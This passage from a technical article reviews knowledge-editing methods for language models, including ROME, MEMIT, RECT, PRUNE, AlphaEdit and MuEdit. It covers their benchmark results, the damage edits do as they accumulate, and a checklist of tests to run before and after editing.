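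| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all four advantages | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Put task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop supplying the correct earlier words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Give no credit for partly correct answers | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the answer continue until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

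The last change made the biggest difference. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Another correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both answers would have received perfect scores on the older tests. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper's main results give ROME 69.1%, still far below 98.5%, on the same model under what appear to be the same final conditions.

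After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, the methods' average success rate was 9.3%. ROME's was about 0.1%, even in a corrected version designed to avoid the single-edit collapses, so correcting that fault evidently doesn't stop damage from accumulating. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% of the new answers, but its average locality score was only 0.09, so it preserved very little else. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, left unrelated answers untouched but got only about 2% of the new ones right.

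New edits also weakened old ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated with each later batch.

### Limiting the size of an update

An obvious remedy is to change less. Gu and colleagues' method, RECT, calculates an ordinary edit and then compares each weight's change with its original value:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{\Delta W}{W}\right|$$

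Gu and colleagues' method keeps the 40% of an edit's weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. The edits kept more than 94% of their reliability and generality, and unrelated abilities such as summarising held up better than when all the changes were kept. Keeping a random 40% worked less well. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues did not know whether the benefit would last through many more edits.

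RECT limits how many weights change but keeps the largest relative changes, so it seems poorly suited to preventing collapse from one oversized update. PRUNE, which doesn't prune neurons despite its name, limits the total size of the accumulated update.

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods after 1,000 edits. The table gives the methods' specificity scores, which measure how well a model preserves facts that have the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject.

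| Method | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 78.7 | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT | 67.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| RECT | 67.6 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| PRUNE | 53.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 77.2 | 78.6 |

RECT barely improved on MEMIT, and PRUNE was much worse. Limiting the size of an update isn't enough, because a small change can still do harm if it points in a direction that many other facts depend on.

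### Changing only the unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (2024) addresses direction instead of size. Write a layer's activations on one input as a column of numbers, *k*, and put the layer's value vectors side by side in a matrix *W*, so that the layer's output is *Wk*. Let *K* hold the activation columns for many inputs that the editor wants to protect. The method calculates a projection matrix *P* that satisfies

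$$PK = 0$$

and applies every edit Δ in the form Δ*P*. The protected outputs then stay the same, however large the edit is:

$$(W+\Delta P)K = WK+\Delta(PK) = WK$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A protected input activates only the first, so its column is (1, 0), and the fact to be edited activates both, so its column is (1, 1). To add a vector *d* to the output for the edited fact, the projected edit leaves the first neuron's value vector unchanged and adds *d* to the second's, so the protected output doesn't change.

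If an input that nobody sampled has activations (0, 2), the edit adds 2*d* to its output, twice the change made to the intended fact. Adding this input to *K* would protect it, but the layer would then have no free direction, so no edit would be possible.

Real layers have thousands of neurons and much more room, but the same limits apply. AlphaEdit builds *K* from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. That many facts would normally use every direction in a layer at least slightly, so the method treats directions with very little activity as unused. The protection is approximate even for the sampled facts, and it is not guaranteed for facts outside the sample.

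*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the method's main results. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.3% of cases, though this is an easier test than writing the new answer unaided. But the specificity score for related subjects fell from 89.5 to 69.0. The score didn't fall on a second dataset with easier, unrelated questions, so a developer who used only that dataset would have missed the loss.

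The protection also weakened as the number of edits grew. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits, the most the original study tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits reduced reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and refusal of unsafe requests in models that had been good at them. Results on newer kinds of model were uneven.

Studies disagree about the consistency score, which measures how well a model's longer texts reflect an edited fact. *AlphaEdit* reports a score of 32.4 for the edited Llama-3-8B. Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4, about the same as for the unedited model, and could not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues measured 24.4 before editing and 32.1 after 1,000 edits. The two later studies disagree even about the unedited model, so the most likely explanation is that they calculate the score differently.

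### Testing beyond listed facts

No list of test questions can cover everything a model knows. Liu and colleagues therefore made new test inputs by adding small random numbers to the word vectors of existing prompts. Some inputs altered only the subject, some only the relation, and some the whole prompt. They fed each one to the model before and after editing and compared the final internal vectors, *h*:

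$$\text{stability}=100\,\cos(h_{\text{before}},h_{\text{after}})$$

An unedited model has a stability score of 100 by definition. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, GPT-2 XL's stability score was 67.7, although the edits had a success score of 99.6. On real prompts related to the edited facts, stability was 75.6.

It is hard to say how many wrong answers these figures represent. Some of the change is desirable, because an input very close to the edited prompt should also produce the new answer. Comparing methods is more informative. On LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT by seven points on the listed facts in the table above, but on the altered inputs it scored 83.3 and MEMIT scored 83.7. The advantage of AlphaEdit's projection disappeared on these inputs, as expected if the projection mainly protects facts that resemble its sample.

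Liu and colleagues also added altered inputs to the editing process and penalised changes to the model's predictions on them. This raised AlphaEdit's stability score by only one or two points in each model. On LLaMA-3, specificity rose from 77.2 to 80.0, while the score for rewordings fell from 91.8 to 90.4.

### When protected subjects compete for space

Protecting more kinds of knowledge leaves less room for edits. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, studied models that receive edits in five areas: English facts, Chinese knowledge, safety, reading comprehension and sentiment. An update that protects two areas can use only the directions that are free in both. The conflict between areas *i* and *j* in one layer is

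$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{\dim(N_i\cap N_j)}{\min(\dim N_i,\dim N_j)}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of directions free in area *i*, and dim counts how many independent directions a set contains. If one area leaves 40 free directions, another leaves 30, and they have six in common, the conflict is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8.

MuEdit orders the areas so that consecutive ones conflict as little as possible. Where the conflict is still high, it makes room for the edit by no longer protecting the weaker directions of one area. The table shows scores for English facts in Llama-3-8B after 500 edits in each area.

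| Method | Order of areas | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Default | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | Lowest conflict | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MuEdit | Default | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MuEdit | Lowest conflict | 0.85 | 0.63 |

In Suresh and Hariharan's study, AlphaEdit scored about 0.91 for generality on the same dataset after 2,000 edits, all to English facts. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that varied edits interfere with each other much more than similar ones do.

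Giving up some protection was worthwhile overall, since MuEdit beat AlphaEdit on both measures even in the default order. In single-area tests, Liang and colleagues found little harm from removing 15% to 30% of the protected directions, but clear damage beyond 45%. MuEdit also preserved performance on summarising and trivia much better than AlphaEdit as the number of areas grew, though its locality was still low.

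### What to measure before and after

A developer should run the same tests on the original and the changed model. For an edit or deletion involving Dublin, these tests could cover the following.

| Measure | What to test | Signs of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Related facts | Consequences of the new fact, and other facts about Ireland | Contradictions, or changes that don't follow from the edit |
| Unrelated facts | Other questions with the answer "Dublin", other countries' capitals, and a broad random sample | Answers that were right and are now wrong |
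| Free generation | Answers and longer texts that run until the model stops | Repetition, false additions, or a return to the old fact |
| Reasoning | Mathematics, and questions that need several steps | Lower accuracy, or unfinished answers |
| Calibration | The model's confidence in its answers, compared with its accuracy | Confident mistakes |
| Safety behaviour | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that look dangerous | More unsafe answers, or more needless refusals |

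The most useful unrelated prompts strongly activate the changed neurons, because the direct effect of changing a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. A developer can find these prompts by running a large, varied set of texts through the original model and recording where those neurons are most active.

For calibration, sort the answers into groups by confidence. If group *b* contains $n_b$ of the *n* answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is

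$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model is about 90% confident in each of 100 answers both before and after an edit, but gets 89 right before it and only 70 after. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from one percentage point to 20. This gap is worth measuring separately because an edit that makes one word much more likely can also do so on prompts it wasn't meant to affect, making the model confidently wrong there.

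Pruning can also weaken a model's safety training, so safety tests are necessary even when the deleted neurons seem unrelated to safety.

Running the full set of tests after every edit would take too long. The size of the weight change and the perplexity on a fixed set of about 50 sentences are quick to check each time, and either can reveal a collapse before the next edit. The full tests should run at regular intervals, along with a check that a sample of earlier edits still works. Both should be repeated after any further training, since it can bring back knowledge that pruning seemed to have removed.
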